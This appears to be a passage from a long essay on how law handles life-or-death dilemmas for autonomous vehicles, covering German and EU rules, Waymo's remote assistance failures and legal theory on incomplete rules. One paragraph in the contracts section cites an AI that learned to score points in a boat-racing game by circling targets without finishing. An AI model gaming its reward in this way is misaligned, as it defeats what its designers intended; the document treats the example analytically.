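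The commission's argument depends largely on the condition that the program lowers everyone's risk equally. Imagine that six people are in the way of a car, five ahead and one to the side, and that whoever the car hits will die. If each person is equally likely to be in any of the six positions, a car that stays on course kills each of them with a probability of 5/6, and a car that swerves does so with a probability of 1/6. All six would choose the swerving car beforehand. But people's positions in traffic aren't random. A postman who walks his round alone may be the single person at the side in half of the crashes that involve him. He would then die in half of those crashes under either program, so the swerve wouldn't help him. If he is alone more often than that, swerving raises his risk even though it saves lives overall. The argument therefore works for a population whose members are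 all about equally likely to be in the larger group, and how close real road users come to that is an empirical question.

The argument also assumes that the decision is made when the car is programmed. A choice among anonymous risks seems easier to justify than a choice among people. But by the time the car swerves, its sensors have located a particular person at the side of the road. Someone who thinks the car "chooses" its victim at that point will not be reassured that an engineer wrote the program years earlier.

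The report does not specify whose lives count as already in danger, so the boundary of the exception for them is unclear. Kirchmair illustrates this with a 1915 case by the jurist Josef Kohler, in which a driver can no longer stop and will kill somebody whether he goes straight on, left or right. If everyone the car can reach is already in danger, the exception covers almost every dilemma and little remains of the ban on offsetting. If only the people straight ahead are, the car may steer within that group to hit fewer of them but may not turn towards a bystander.

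Hilgendorf, who chaired the responsible working group, had already published a view between these positions in 2015. According to Kirchmair, he held that killing an innocent person is always unlawful, however many people it saves, but that wrongs come in degrees and there is still a duty to keep deaths as low as possible. His view was therefore closer to minimising deaths than the wording of Rule 9 suggests.

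The commission was also cautious about how to weigh the lives of a car's occupants against those of other people. In one of its examples, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. The members say the user has no duty to give up his own life, so his protection does not automatically rank below that of innocent people. They add that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not. These two statements support opposite choices in the hillside case, and the report does not resolve the conflict.

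### What became law

In its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), a bill to amend the Road Traffic Act, Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung) proposed national rules to apply until the European Union had its own. It argued that waiting longer would endanger Germany's leading position, and had sent the bill to the upper house as particularly urgent. A committee of the Bundestag, the lower house, recommended an amended version with the votes of the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats and the opposition Free Democrats. The act came into force in July 2021.

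Section 1e(2) no. 2 requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system. In Kirchmair's translation, this system

- (a) is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- (b) takes into account the importance of the legal interests if it cannot avoid harming one or another, with human life having the highest priority;
- (c) does not provide for further weighting by personal characteristics if the unavoidable harm is to human life.

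A year later the ministry issued the decree, which contains the details of approval and another rule on dilemmas, which lawyers call the "Mercedes rule". If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other road users or uninvolved third parties, it must not give those people's protection lower priority than its occupants'.

| The commission's rule (2017) | Act (2021) | Decree (2022) |
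|---|---|---|
| Reduce harm (Rule 2) | Yes, clause (a) | No addition |
| People before animals and property (Rule 7) | Yes, clause (b), in looser wording | No addition |
| Nobody can standardise genuine dilemmas (Rule 8) | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| No distinction by personal features (Rule 9) | Yes, clause (c) | No addition |
| No offsetting of lives (Rule 9) | Dropped | Still absent |
| No sacrifice of uninvolved people (Rule 9) | Dropped | Replaced by a ban on preferring occupants |

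The change to Rule 7 is small but sensible. The commission wanted cars to accept any property damage to prevent any injury. The act puts human *life* first and otherwise requires the system to consider how important each interest is. This allows more flexibility in cases like the oil tanker, where a rigid order of priority could do more damage than it prevents.

The decree weakens the rule on uninvolved people. Under Rule 9, a car with five passengers could not save them by running over a woman on the pavement, because she had no part in creating the risk. The decree only forbids the car from valuing her protection less than theirs. A manufacturer could argue that its car values every life equally, inside or outside the car, and saves the greater number. Von Hugo's original policy would clearly be illegal because it gave owners priority for being owners, but a policy that favours occupants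 whenever they outnumber the people at risk outside the car might be legal.

Rule 8 has no counterpart in the act, but the commission also suggested under that rule that a public agency collect the lessons of accidents. The bill partly provided for this by requiring a vehicle's keeper to store data on accidents and near-accidents and allowing the federal vehicle authority to collect the data.

### Five people ahead, one to the side

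Suppose an autonomous car with one passenger can no longer stop. It will hit five pedestrians if it stays on course, or one standing to the side if it swerves. The passenger is safe either way. Kirchmair uses nearly the same case to test the act.

Clause (a) does not specify whether reducing harm includes moving it onto someone who would otherwise have been safe, which the commission had argued about. The clause seems to favour swerving, because one death is less harm than five, but a system can also reduce harm by braking as hard as possible and staying in its lane. Clause (b) ranks different kinds of interest, so it does not decide a case with human lives on both sides. Clause (c) would prevent the car from sparing the single pedestrian because she is a child, but group size is not a personal characteristic. The Mercedes rule does not apply, since the occupant is in no danger. The car therefore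 complies with the act's wording whether it swerves or stays on course. As Kirchmair concludes, the act contains neither a general ban on offsetting nor an explicit duty to protect as many people as possible.

It gets harder once the outcomes are uncertain, as they nearly always are. Say the car has slowed down a little. Each of the five people ahead now has a 10% risk of dying if it stays on course, while the one at the side, who is closer, has a 60% risk if it swerves. The expected number of deaths is

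- 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 if the car stays on course;
- 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 if it swerves.

A car that minimises expected deaths stays on course, while one that minimises the number of people it hits still swerves. If the risk to each of the five rises to 20%, staying on course leads to 1.0 expected deaths, and swerving now has the lower total. But a car that minimises the greatest risk to any one person would stay on course, because 20% is less than 60%. The act does not define "harm", and all three programs reduce it in some sense.

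Kirchmair argues more generally that a program, unlike a human driver, needs a precise rule, so a law meant to govern programs has to contain numbers.

### Who decides instead

The manufacturer decides first. Under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ministry's decree, the company applies for an operating permit and declares that its vehicle meets the requirements. It hands over a safety concept, a description of the vehicle's functions and a catalogue of test scenarios, among other documents. The vehicle itself has to do three things to avoid collisions:

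1. It detects other road users, uninvolved people, animals and objects around it.
2. It weighs the risks to all the legal interests concerned, following section 1e(2) no. 2, and predicts how everyone and everything will move. For this it assumes that moving vehicles slow down by at most ten metres per second squared.
3. It carries out a manoeuvre that fits the result, such as braking or swerving.

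Although the decree gives a figure for how hard other cars can brake, it includes none for comparing one life with five. The company has to decide how to make that comparison, either through an explicit rule or as a by-product of how its software scores possible paths.

The Federal Motor Transport Authority then checks the application. It can demand further information, test a vehicle, or have outside experts test it. It grants the permit if the vehicle meets the requirements and does not endanger life or limb. Manufacturers need its approval for later changes to the vehicle and must give it access to software and algorithms on request. The authority must revoke the permit if the vehicles no longer comply. These rules were still in force in the version of the decree amended in May 2026.

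These are strong powers, but they help little with the choice between five lives and one. The act gives officials assessing a car no basis for preferring one program to the other. The authority may attach conditions to a permit at any time to ensure safe operation and compliance with the law, so it could perhaps require a particular choice. It would then be setting moral policy for the whole country without guidance from parliament. If it sets no such requirement, two manufacturers can program cars on the same streets to make opposite choices.

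A separate authority approves the area where the vehicle may drive. Its decision affects how often dilemmas come up, but not what the vehicle does in them, since a shuttle on a quiet campus will simply meet fewer than a taxi in a city centre.

The act also provides for a human "technical supervisor" who can approve manoeuvres remotely, but a crash like this one would happen too quickly for anyone to consult her.

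Manufacturers probably don't think of themselves as deciding who dies. Kirchmair cites a 2021 study of company documents by Martinho and colleagues, which found that only one firm, Nuro, came close to describing what its vehicles would do in a dilemma. Nuro's delivery vehicles carry no passengers and would prioritize people's safety over parcels. Kirchmair expects companies to avoid the subject unless regulators force them to address it, because no answer helps them sell cars.

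### Kirchmair's criticism and the case for restraint

Kirchmair thinks that the legislature avoided the hardest question and that the act is therefore a poor model for other countries. He bases his argument on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and obliges states to take precautions against known dangers, including road traffic. Private people may make life-or-death decisions only in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake. A company or car owner choosing a program does not face an emergency, so the decision belongs to the law.

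He then goes through what a state could do, and every option needs a justification:

- If it requires cars to save the larger group, it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller one.
- If it forbids this, it lets more people die who could have lived.
- If it requires a random choice, more people die in total than if cars always saved the larger group.
- If it decides nothing, private companies decide.

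Germany chose the last of these. Kirchmair argues that this is a choice like the others, and that the state has to defend it.

The German legislature had constitutional reasons for its restraint. Most German legal scholars understand the guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives against each other. This tradition owes much to Kant, who held that nobody may use a person merely as a means, and Hilgendorf traces the legal position to court decisions about the murder of mentally ill people under the Nazis. A statute requiring cars to swerve into one pedestrian to save several others could well have failed in the Constitutional Court. Kirchmair finds the legislature's silence understandable given this history, and suspects that disagreement in the ethics commission contributed to it.

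These reasons explain why parliament did not require cars to save the larger group, but not why it dropped the ban on offsetting. If the constitution clearly forbids offsetting, parliament could have copied that sentence of Rule 9 into the act without legal risk. Perhaps it considered the sentence superfluous, or perhaps it wanted to leave the matter open, as the commission's own exception did. In the second case, parliament seems to have been postponing the question more than respecting the constitution. The constitution still applies to whatever a manufacturer programs, so a court might one day forbid programming that the act allows.

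Kirchmair goes further, arguing that the law might well favor saving the larger group, perhaps even where the people in the smaller one are almost certain to die. He reasons that road users, unlike the passengers of a hijacked plane, all face similar risks and form what lawyers call a community of danger. They would choose to save the larger group if they had to set the rules without knowing their own place under them, as in John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Kirchmair also argues that a car distributes probabilities of harm rather than carrying out a targeted killing. The number of victims already matters in other areas of law, for example in punishing genocide differently from murder. He also cites surveys that show broad public support for saving more lives.

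This part of Kirchmair's case is weaker than his criticism of silence. Hilgendorf, whom he cites on other points, denies that road traffic is a community of danger, and the example of the postman shows why one might. The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on such a program. The nearest case Kirchmair finds is *Finogenov*, about the potentially lethal gas that Russian forces used to end a hostage-taking in a Moscow theatre. The court accepted its use because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. But as Kirchmair concedes, the gas was also meant to save the people it endangered, while a pedestrian at the side of the road gains nothing from the swerve. He also argues that treating one life as worth as much as any number of lives would, in the extreme, allow humanity to die out. That is a reason to care about how many people die, but it does not follow that a state may direct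 a car at a bystander.

One can accept the criticism without accepting Kirchmair's answer. A parliament could end the silence by forbidding the swerve, requiring it only above a certain difference in expected deaths, or making manufacturers publish what their cars do. The last option would not need a consensus on offsetting, and it's close to the commission's Rule 12, which calls for public, independently reviewed guidance on programming.

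### European, UN and British rules

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert group advising the European Commission (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) treats a dilemma as an extreme case of distributing risk among road users. A car does this whenever it chooses its speed or its distance from a cyclist, and it's hard to name the moment when this turns into a dilemma. The group adds that it may be impermissible to let a car actively choose to collide with a specific individual. So it prescribes no outcome. It considers a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable by default if the car followed the group's ethical and legal principles throughout the sequence that led to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

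Their main principle for distributing risk is to reduce inequalities between groups of road users. If cyclists account for 5% of the time people spend on the road but 15% of the deaths, regulators could require cars to slow down near cyclists or give them more room, as long as total harm to other road users does not rise.

This describes driving better than the trolley problem does, and it directs attention to the seconds before a crash, when a car can still do the most good. But the choice between five and one remains. If the car's behaviour "emerges" from how it distributes risk, someone has chosen how it does so, and a different choice would send the car in a different direction. The principle about cyclists doesn't help when all six people are pedestrians. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend discussing the implications of their approach with the public, and recording dilemmas afterwards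 so that developers can improve the software.

EU law came closer to the German model. In August 2022 the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. As Kirchmair quotes it, a vehicle must not weigh people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, and must not rank human life outside the vehicle below human life inside it. The first rule matches clause (c) of the German act almost word for word, and the second matches the Mercedes rule just as closely. The regulation has no provision on the size of groups. It requires vehicles to "minimise risks to safety of the vehicle occupants and other road users", and Kirchmair notes that one could read this either as including a swerve towards the smaller group or as not including it.

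The regulation adds that a vehicle's strategy for avoiding or mitigating collisions should take account of road users' vulnerability. This fits the expert group's advice but may conflict with the ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. Giving a wheelchair user more room looks like good driving, but steering away from her and towards a younger, fitter pedestrian in an unavoidable crash looks like the weighting that the regulation forbids. Both responses are based on her vulnerability, and a single program may produce both.

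The United Nations rules mostly concern crashes that a car can avoid. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a human driver remains available to take over. Mercedes received one of the first approvals under it in December 2021. In states that choose to apply it, an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. The regulation requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one. In the case of the five and the one, the car can avoid the first collision only by causing the second, so this duty does not apply. The regulation does not explicitly forbid the swerve, but its general ban on causing preventable collisions could count against swerving.

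In Britain, Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024 but left most of the substance to a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must publish. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. The act has no rule on personal characteristics, occupants or the number of people at risk, so any answer to a dilemma would have to come from the statement or from the officials who apply it. The comparison with a careful and competent driver is useful for speed and distance, where people broadly agree on what such a driver does. It is much less useful for a choice between five lives and one, because careful drivers disagree about it and few have ever had to make it. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

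## Is there time to ask a human?

When a law leaves a choice open, a person on call could make it if she can answer in time. There is almost never time in a crash, but most other decisions allow more. Several companies already employ people to answer requests from driverless vehicles. The requests are about traffic rather than ethics, but the companies' experience shows how long escalation takes and how it goes wrong.

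### How a driverless car asks for help

The robotaxi company Waymo calls its remote assistants "fleet response". Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that approaches a construction site with oddly placed cones. The car's request for help goes through five steps.

1. The trigger is the software's uncertainty about which lane the cones close.
2. The car sends this question to a pool of agents, and the system assigns it to a free agent with the right training. She sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and she can rewind the video.
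3. She indicates which lane is closed. In harder cases she can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.
4. The software checks her advice against what the sensors now show, and uses or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car puts off following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride into it.
5. If the connection fails or the advice is unsafe, the fallback is to stop or pull over. A roadside crew collects the car if it can't continue.

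The car drives itself the whole time, even while it waits for a human to answer. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that if a truck gets no reply, it makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent has answered. It also wrote that a car may ask as an extra check, even when the software could confidently proceed. The threshold for asking is therefore low, which became a problem in San Francisco.

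Other companies divide the work differently. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before asking for help, and they send a proposed plan that the agent can approve or change. Tesla's staff can also steer a car remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help, so outsiders can't tell how much these services depend on people.

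### Germany's technical supervisor

The German act of 2021 has few rules on whom a car may hit, but quite specific ones on asking a human for help. It requires every autonomous vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the whole journey.

If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle can get past only by crossing a solid line, it must first enter a "minimal-risk condition". This usually means stopping somewhere suitable. The vehicle then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge it. If she approves, the vehicle must still check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. The vehicle must also enter the minimal-risk condition if the radio link breaks.

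German law thus requires the vehicle to stop before asking a human, whereas a Waymo car may ask while still moving. Stopping first removes most of the time pressure, as long as the vehicle isn't in anyone's way. The supervisor's question is also a little closer to a moral one than the question about the cones, because she has to decide whether getting the passengers moving and clearing the road justifies breaking a traffic rule. Two duties conflict, though not much is at stake.

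### How long an answer takes

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. About half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The median time for a signal to travel one way between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

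*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 comparison of the companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, lists average one-way latencies from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility reported the highest worst-case latency, 500 milliseconds, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but it finds no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

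The report treats latency as a serious danger, but it is only a small part of the wait:

total wait = time in the queue + signal to the agent + time to look and answer + signal back

Waymo says the average wait for a human agent's answer is "a matter of seconds". An answer from the Philippines takes 0.2 seconds longer than one from Michigan, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres in that time. If the agent thinks for one more second, the car travels another 14 metres. If the agent is busy with other cars, the wait could be minutes.

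### The arithmetic of a crash

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. Assume that the signals take 0.3 seconds there and back, and that the agent answers within 2 seconds, which is fast for someone who has only just seen the scene. Before the answer arrives, the car travels

13.9 × 2.3 ≈ 32 metres.

If it brakes at 7 m/s² instead, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs

13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 14 metres

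and stops after 2 seconds. The car's own short reaction time would add a few metres. So if it has enough room to wait for an answer at full speed, it usually has more than enough room to stop, and if it stops there is no crash to ask about.

The dilemma arises when someone is less than 14 metres from the car. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead and the car brakes fully, it still hits the pedestrian 0.9 seconds later, at about 26 km/h. By then, the agent would not yet have understood the picture on her screen.

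An answer could sometimes arrive before an unavoidable crash. On ice, where the car might brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 48 metres to stop. At 130 km/h on a dry motorway, it needs 93 metres and about 5 seconds, so the answer would come a little over a second before the car hit someone 85 metres ahead. But the agent would have had only two seconds to decide who gets hit, on a road she had never seen, which is no better than a driver's snap judgement.

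Waymo told Markey that its requests for help aren't designed for avoiding collisions in real time, which is the software's job. In Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, for example, a girl on her way to school ran into the road in front of a Waymo car. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h) before it hit her. This takes 0.7 seconds at the braking rate assumed above. She had minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports from the federal investigation that the human's part came after the crash, when an agent in Michigan called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb.

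### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars already had a general instruction to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They still sometimes asked a human agent to confirm, a precaution the company had introduced when its fleet was small. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests piled up. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company paused its service and told the cars to pull over.

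The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists 1,593 stops lasting two minutes or more. The Voice of San Francisco says this figure comes from Waymo's own data. City dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one of those calls. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that Waymo vehicles held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

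Such a backlog can form when many cars need help at once. Seventy agents who each need 30 seconds per question can answer 140 questions a minute. This may be plenty on an ordinary day, because different cars need help at different times. But if 500 cars need help at the same moment, the last one waits about three and a half minutes, probably at a junction. The 30 seconds and the 500 cars are invented figures, but any call centre staffed for unrelated requests will fall behind when one event triggers them all.

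Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that companies are bad at prioritizing requests when there are more than staff can handle. The order of responses mattered because some robotaxis were blocking others. Smith also speculates that the cars may have rejected the agents' recommendations.

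Smith also objects to the fallback itself. Under the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 vehicle can reach a safe condition without human help. He argues that if a car that needs advice simply pauses in a lane of traffic, in a way a human driver would not, level 3 would be the better label. This is a fair objection to escalation in general. Stopping may have kept these cars from hitting anyone, but it was not safe for the person waiting for the ambulance.

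Waymo responded by changing the general instruction for the whole fleet, with an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. This seems right, because hundreds of cars were sending requests about the same question, and someone could have answered it once for all of them.

### The wrong answer in Austin

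Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, since the start of the school year, although state law requires drivers to stop for a bus that is showing its stop signals. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal National Transportation Safety Board, describes one such incident in detail.

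At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus was picking up children on a street with two lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

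In his report, Markey cites the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. He asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether she had received an outdated picture. Neither problem seems likely to explain the case. The agent was in Michigan, and the foreign licences that worry Markey belong to Waymo's staff in the Philippines. A delay of a few tenths of a second would be unlikely to hide stop arms that stayed out as long as these did. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

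The incident also shows a limit on the car's power to reject advice. When an agent proposes a path, the sensors can show whether a cyclist is in it. In this case, though, the car had asked about the signals, presumably because its software was uncertain about them. It had little to check the answer against, and asking would be pointless if it overruled every answer that differed from its own best guess. A better safeguard would be to require stronger evidence for driving on than for staying put, because waiting delays the car by a minute or so, while passing a bus could kill a child. Somebody would have to build that preference into the software beforehand.

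Neither Austin nor San Francisco involved a moral dilemma. In Austin the law was clear, and the question was whether the signals were on. In San Francisco the cars had the right rule and sent requests to humans as a precaution. So the cases are evidence about delay, overload and human error, but not about how well people on call judge moral conflicts. A moral question would probably take them longer to answer.

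The software did no better than the agent. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 for an update meant to stop the violations. By late January the Austin school district had counted 23 violations, some of them after the recall, and it asked Waymo to stay off the roads when school buses were running. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had fixed the defect. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update.

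### New rules on remote assistance

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* requires companies that want to run these vehicles to describe what triggers a request for help, how long responses take, and the average and maximum latencies. Its definition of what they must describe sets no maximum for any of these. Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. That addresses the 53 minutes on hold, but it applies to firefighters who phone the company, not to cars waiting for an agent.

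Companies must now report each time a vehicle gets stuck in a lane of traffic and a person has to drive it or fetch it. They must state how long it stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their vehicles got stuck at once. But they don't have to report a car that blocks a junction for five minutes and drives on once a human has answered its request. Many of the San Francisco stops might therefore never have appeared in such reports.

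The definition of a safe stop has a similar gap. California defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped in the middle of a junction might meet this definition even if it is blocking an ambulance.

Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is preparing a bill, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office says the bill will set standards for latency and for agents' work locations and qualifications. A latency limit would cover the shortest part of the wait. A more useful rule would limit the whole wait, including time in the queue, and make companies test whether they can meet that limit with hundreds of requests at once.

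### Seconds, minutes, hours and days

Escalation is feasible if the human can answer while the system can still do what they choose, and if waiting does less harm than a wrong decision would.

| Time available | Example | What a human can do |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds or less | A car can't stop before it hits someone | Nothing useful, so a policy has to decide |
| Up to about a minute | A car has stopped for a school bus | Answer one narrow question, if an agent is free |
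| Minutes | Mrs Brandt refuses her heart pill | Read the chart and talk to her |
| Hours | Two patients need the last dose by evening | Consult colleagues, and look for another dose |
| Days | A resident has refused her medicine all week | Bring together the doctor, the family and an ethics committee |

Driverless cars also face decisions like those in the third row. After a shooting in Austin, a police officer needed to move a Waymo car out of the way. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he got into the car, switched off the autonomous system with the company's help and drove it to a nearby garage. Waymo says this took less than three minutes. That is quick enough for many purposes, but not if the car is keeping help from someone who is bleeding.

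Designers can sometimes give the human more time. A medicine dispenser that counts its stock only when a dose is due leaves the nurse a few minutes to choose between two patients. If it counts every morning, she learns of the shortage hours earlier and can probably order more.

In that case the shortage was only a quasi-dilemma, and the extra time resolves it. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that a system can miss an acceptable option because it lacks some fact about its surroundings. A person on call may know that fact, for example that the next ward has a spare dose. Sometimes the situation changes, which Waymo gives as one reason its cars often don't need the answer they asked for.

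A system can also act to find out more while it waits. Kasenberg and colleagues warn that this is riskier than thinking, because an exploratory action may make things worse or prevent the solution. They suggest that some actions that are very unlikely to do harm, such as shouting and waving at workers on a railway track, may still be obligatory.

Waiting for an answer often harms people who have nothing to do with the question, such as the patient in the ambulance delayed by a robotaxi that was unsure about a traffic light. A trigger based only on the risk to the car and the people it might hit will therefore make the system ask too often, and in the wrong places. At a dark junction, a car could turn off or pull over before asking, so that a slow answer would mostly delay its own passengers.

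## Can the hard cases be foreseen?

When there is no time to ask anyone, a system can only follow a policy written earlier by people who had to guess which cases it would meet. Lawmakers have always had this problem. Philosophers of law have explained why lawmakers' guesses fall short, and economists have worked out when a general rule is worth writing anyway.

### Why general rules run out

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that every law is general, but that on some subjects no general statement is correct in all cases. The lawgiver therefore has to go by the usual case, knowing that he will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blames the variety of human affairs for this, not the lawgiver. When an exception turns up, someone should decide it as the lawgiver would have if he had been present and had known of it. Aristotle calls this correction *equity* and compares it to a mason's ruler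 made of lead, which bends to fit the stone.

Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that lawmakers who want to punish wounding with a weapon couldn't list every kind and size of weapon in a lifetime, so they use broad words. A man who hits somebody while wearing a ring is then guilty under the text of the law, but innocent under equity. Aristotle adds that lawmakers overlook some gaps and leave others on purpose, because they can't define the matter exactly. A regulator of care robots can plan for the gaps she leaves on purpose, for instance by naming someone to call, but not for the ones she hasn't noticed.

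The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, uses the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges of a rule its *open texture*, and he traces it to two handicaps of lawmakers. They are ignorant of fact, because they can't know every combination of circumstances the future will bring. Their aim is also indeterminate. They decided that quiet in the park mattered more than letting people drive there, but they never thought about toy cars, so when one arrives someone still has to decide how much quiet to give up for a child's pleasure.

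Lawmakers could avoid this by defining "vehicle" so rigidly that the definition always settles the answer. Hart objects that they would be settling questions "in the dark", and that the rule would prohibit things they would have wanted to allow. A robot needs such rigid definitions anyway, like the second refusal in the rule for Mrs Brandt's heart medicine. A park keeper applying a vague rule may notice his doubt, but a program with a sharp definition produces an answer even if nobody ever thought about the case.

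Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought the problem extended beyond borderline cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts their 1958 debate, in which Fuller used a counterexample to argue that the words of a rule never determine a legal outcome by themselves. He imagined that citizens want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but it is hard to believe that the ban on vehicles was meant to cover it.

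Fuller's truck is a useful example even for those who doubt his general conclusion. Suppose Mrs Brandt takes her pill from the robot and leaves it on the saucer. It is unclear whether she has refused it, and a well-designed robot might detect the uncertainty, as with the toy car. Now suppose the pharmacy has changed its supplier, and the pill that used to be white is yellow. Mrs Brandt thinks it is somebody else's and refuses it twice. She is clear-headed and has heard what may happen without her medicine, so her refusal meets every term of the rule. The robot logs it, although she wants her heart medicine. This case, like the truck, is hard to catch because the wording of the rule gives the robot no reason to hesitate.

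### Gaps in contracts and in instructions to machines

Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what each party does and receives in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that even a simple agreement falls far short of this. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

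Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that instructions to AI systems are incomplete in the same way. Many systems learn from a *reward function*, a formula that scores their behaviour. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the reward. The system learned to score well by circling a few targets without ever finishing the race. They regard such mismatches between formula and intention as routine and largely unavoidable.

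Some of the reasons they give for gaps in contracts are human limits. People fail to think of a contingency, or decide that looking for more isn't worth the effort. Sometimes they know what matters but can't put it in terms that a court could verify or a machine could learn. But people also leave gaps deliberately when they expect to know more later. They may plan to renegotiate, or to have a third party such as a judge complete the contract. Runtime escalation resembles leaving the gap to a third party. A home that has its robot call the nurse leaves the decision to someone who will know on the day whether the dose went up last week.

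Contracts can also have gaps because a party deliberately keeps quiet about a missing contingency, since raising it would reveal something that weakens her position. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think this carries over easily to machines and their designers, who don't bargain with each other. But it does seem to apply to manufacturers and regulators. A company that has seen its cars handle a certain kind of junction badly has a reason not to suggest a rule about it, so the company may already know about some of the cases the regulator fails to foresee.

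Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill many of them. A carer told to offer the pill twice will check the label if the resident insists it is the wrong one, although nobody wrote that down. A robot has only as much of this background knowledge as its designers managed to give it, so a rule that is good enough for a carer may leave a robot with many more unforeseen cases.

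### How often will cars meet a dilemma?

People have imagined in great detail a driverless car that must hit either five pedestrians or one, but they disagree about whether this will ever happen. De Freitas and colleagues (2020), in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, think such scenarios are too contrived to be of practical use and should not inform engineering or policy. They doubt that a car will face a stark choice between lives, or recognise it as one.

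A car would have serious difficulty recognising a real dilemma. It would have to establish within a fraction of a second that braking is not enough, which manoeuvres remain, and whom each would kill. It would also need enough grip to carry out its choice. If real dilemmas are very rare, even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a car meets a dilemma once every 12 billion miles, and its software mistakes an ordinary emergency for one every 120 million miles. There would be 100 false alarms for each real case. If the car were programmed to hit one person to save five, then nearly every time it did so, it could have avoided hitting anybody. The false-alarm rate is invented, but the example gives a reason to prefer policies that do little damage when the car has misjudged the situation, such as braking hard in its lane.

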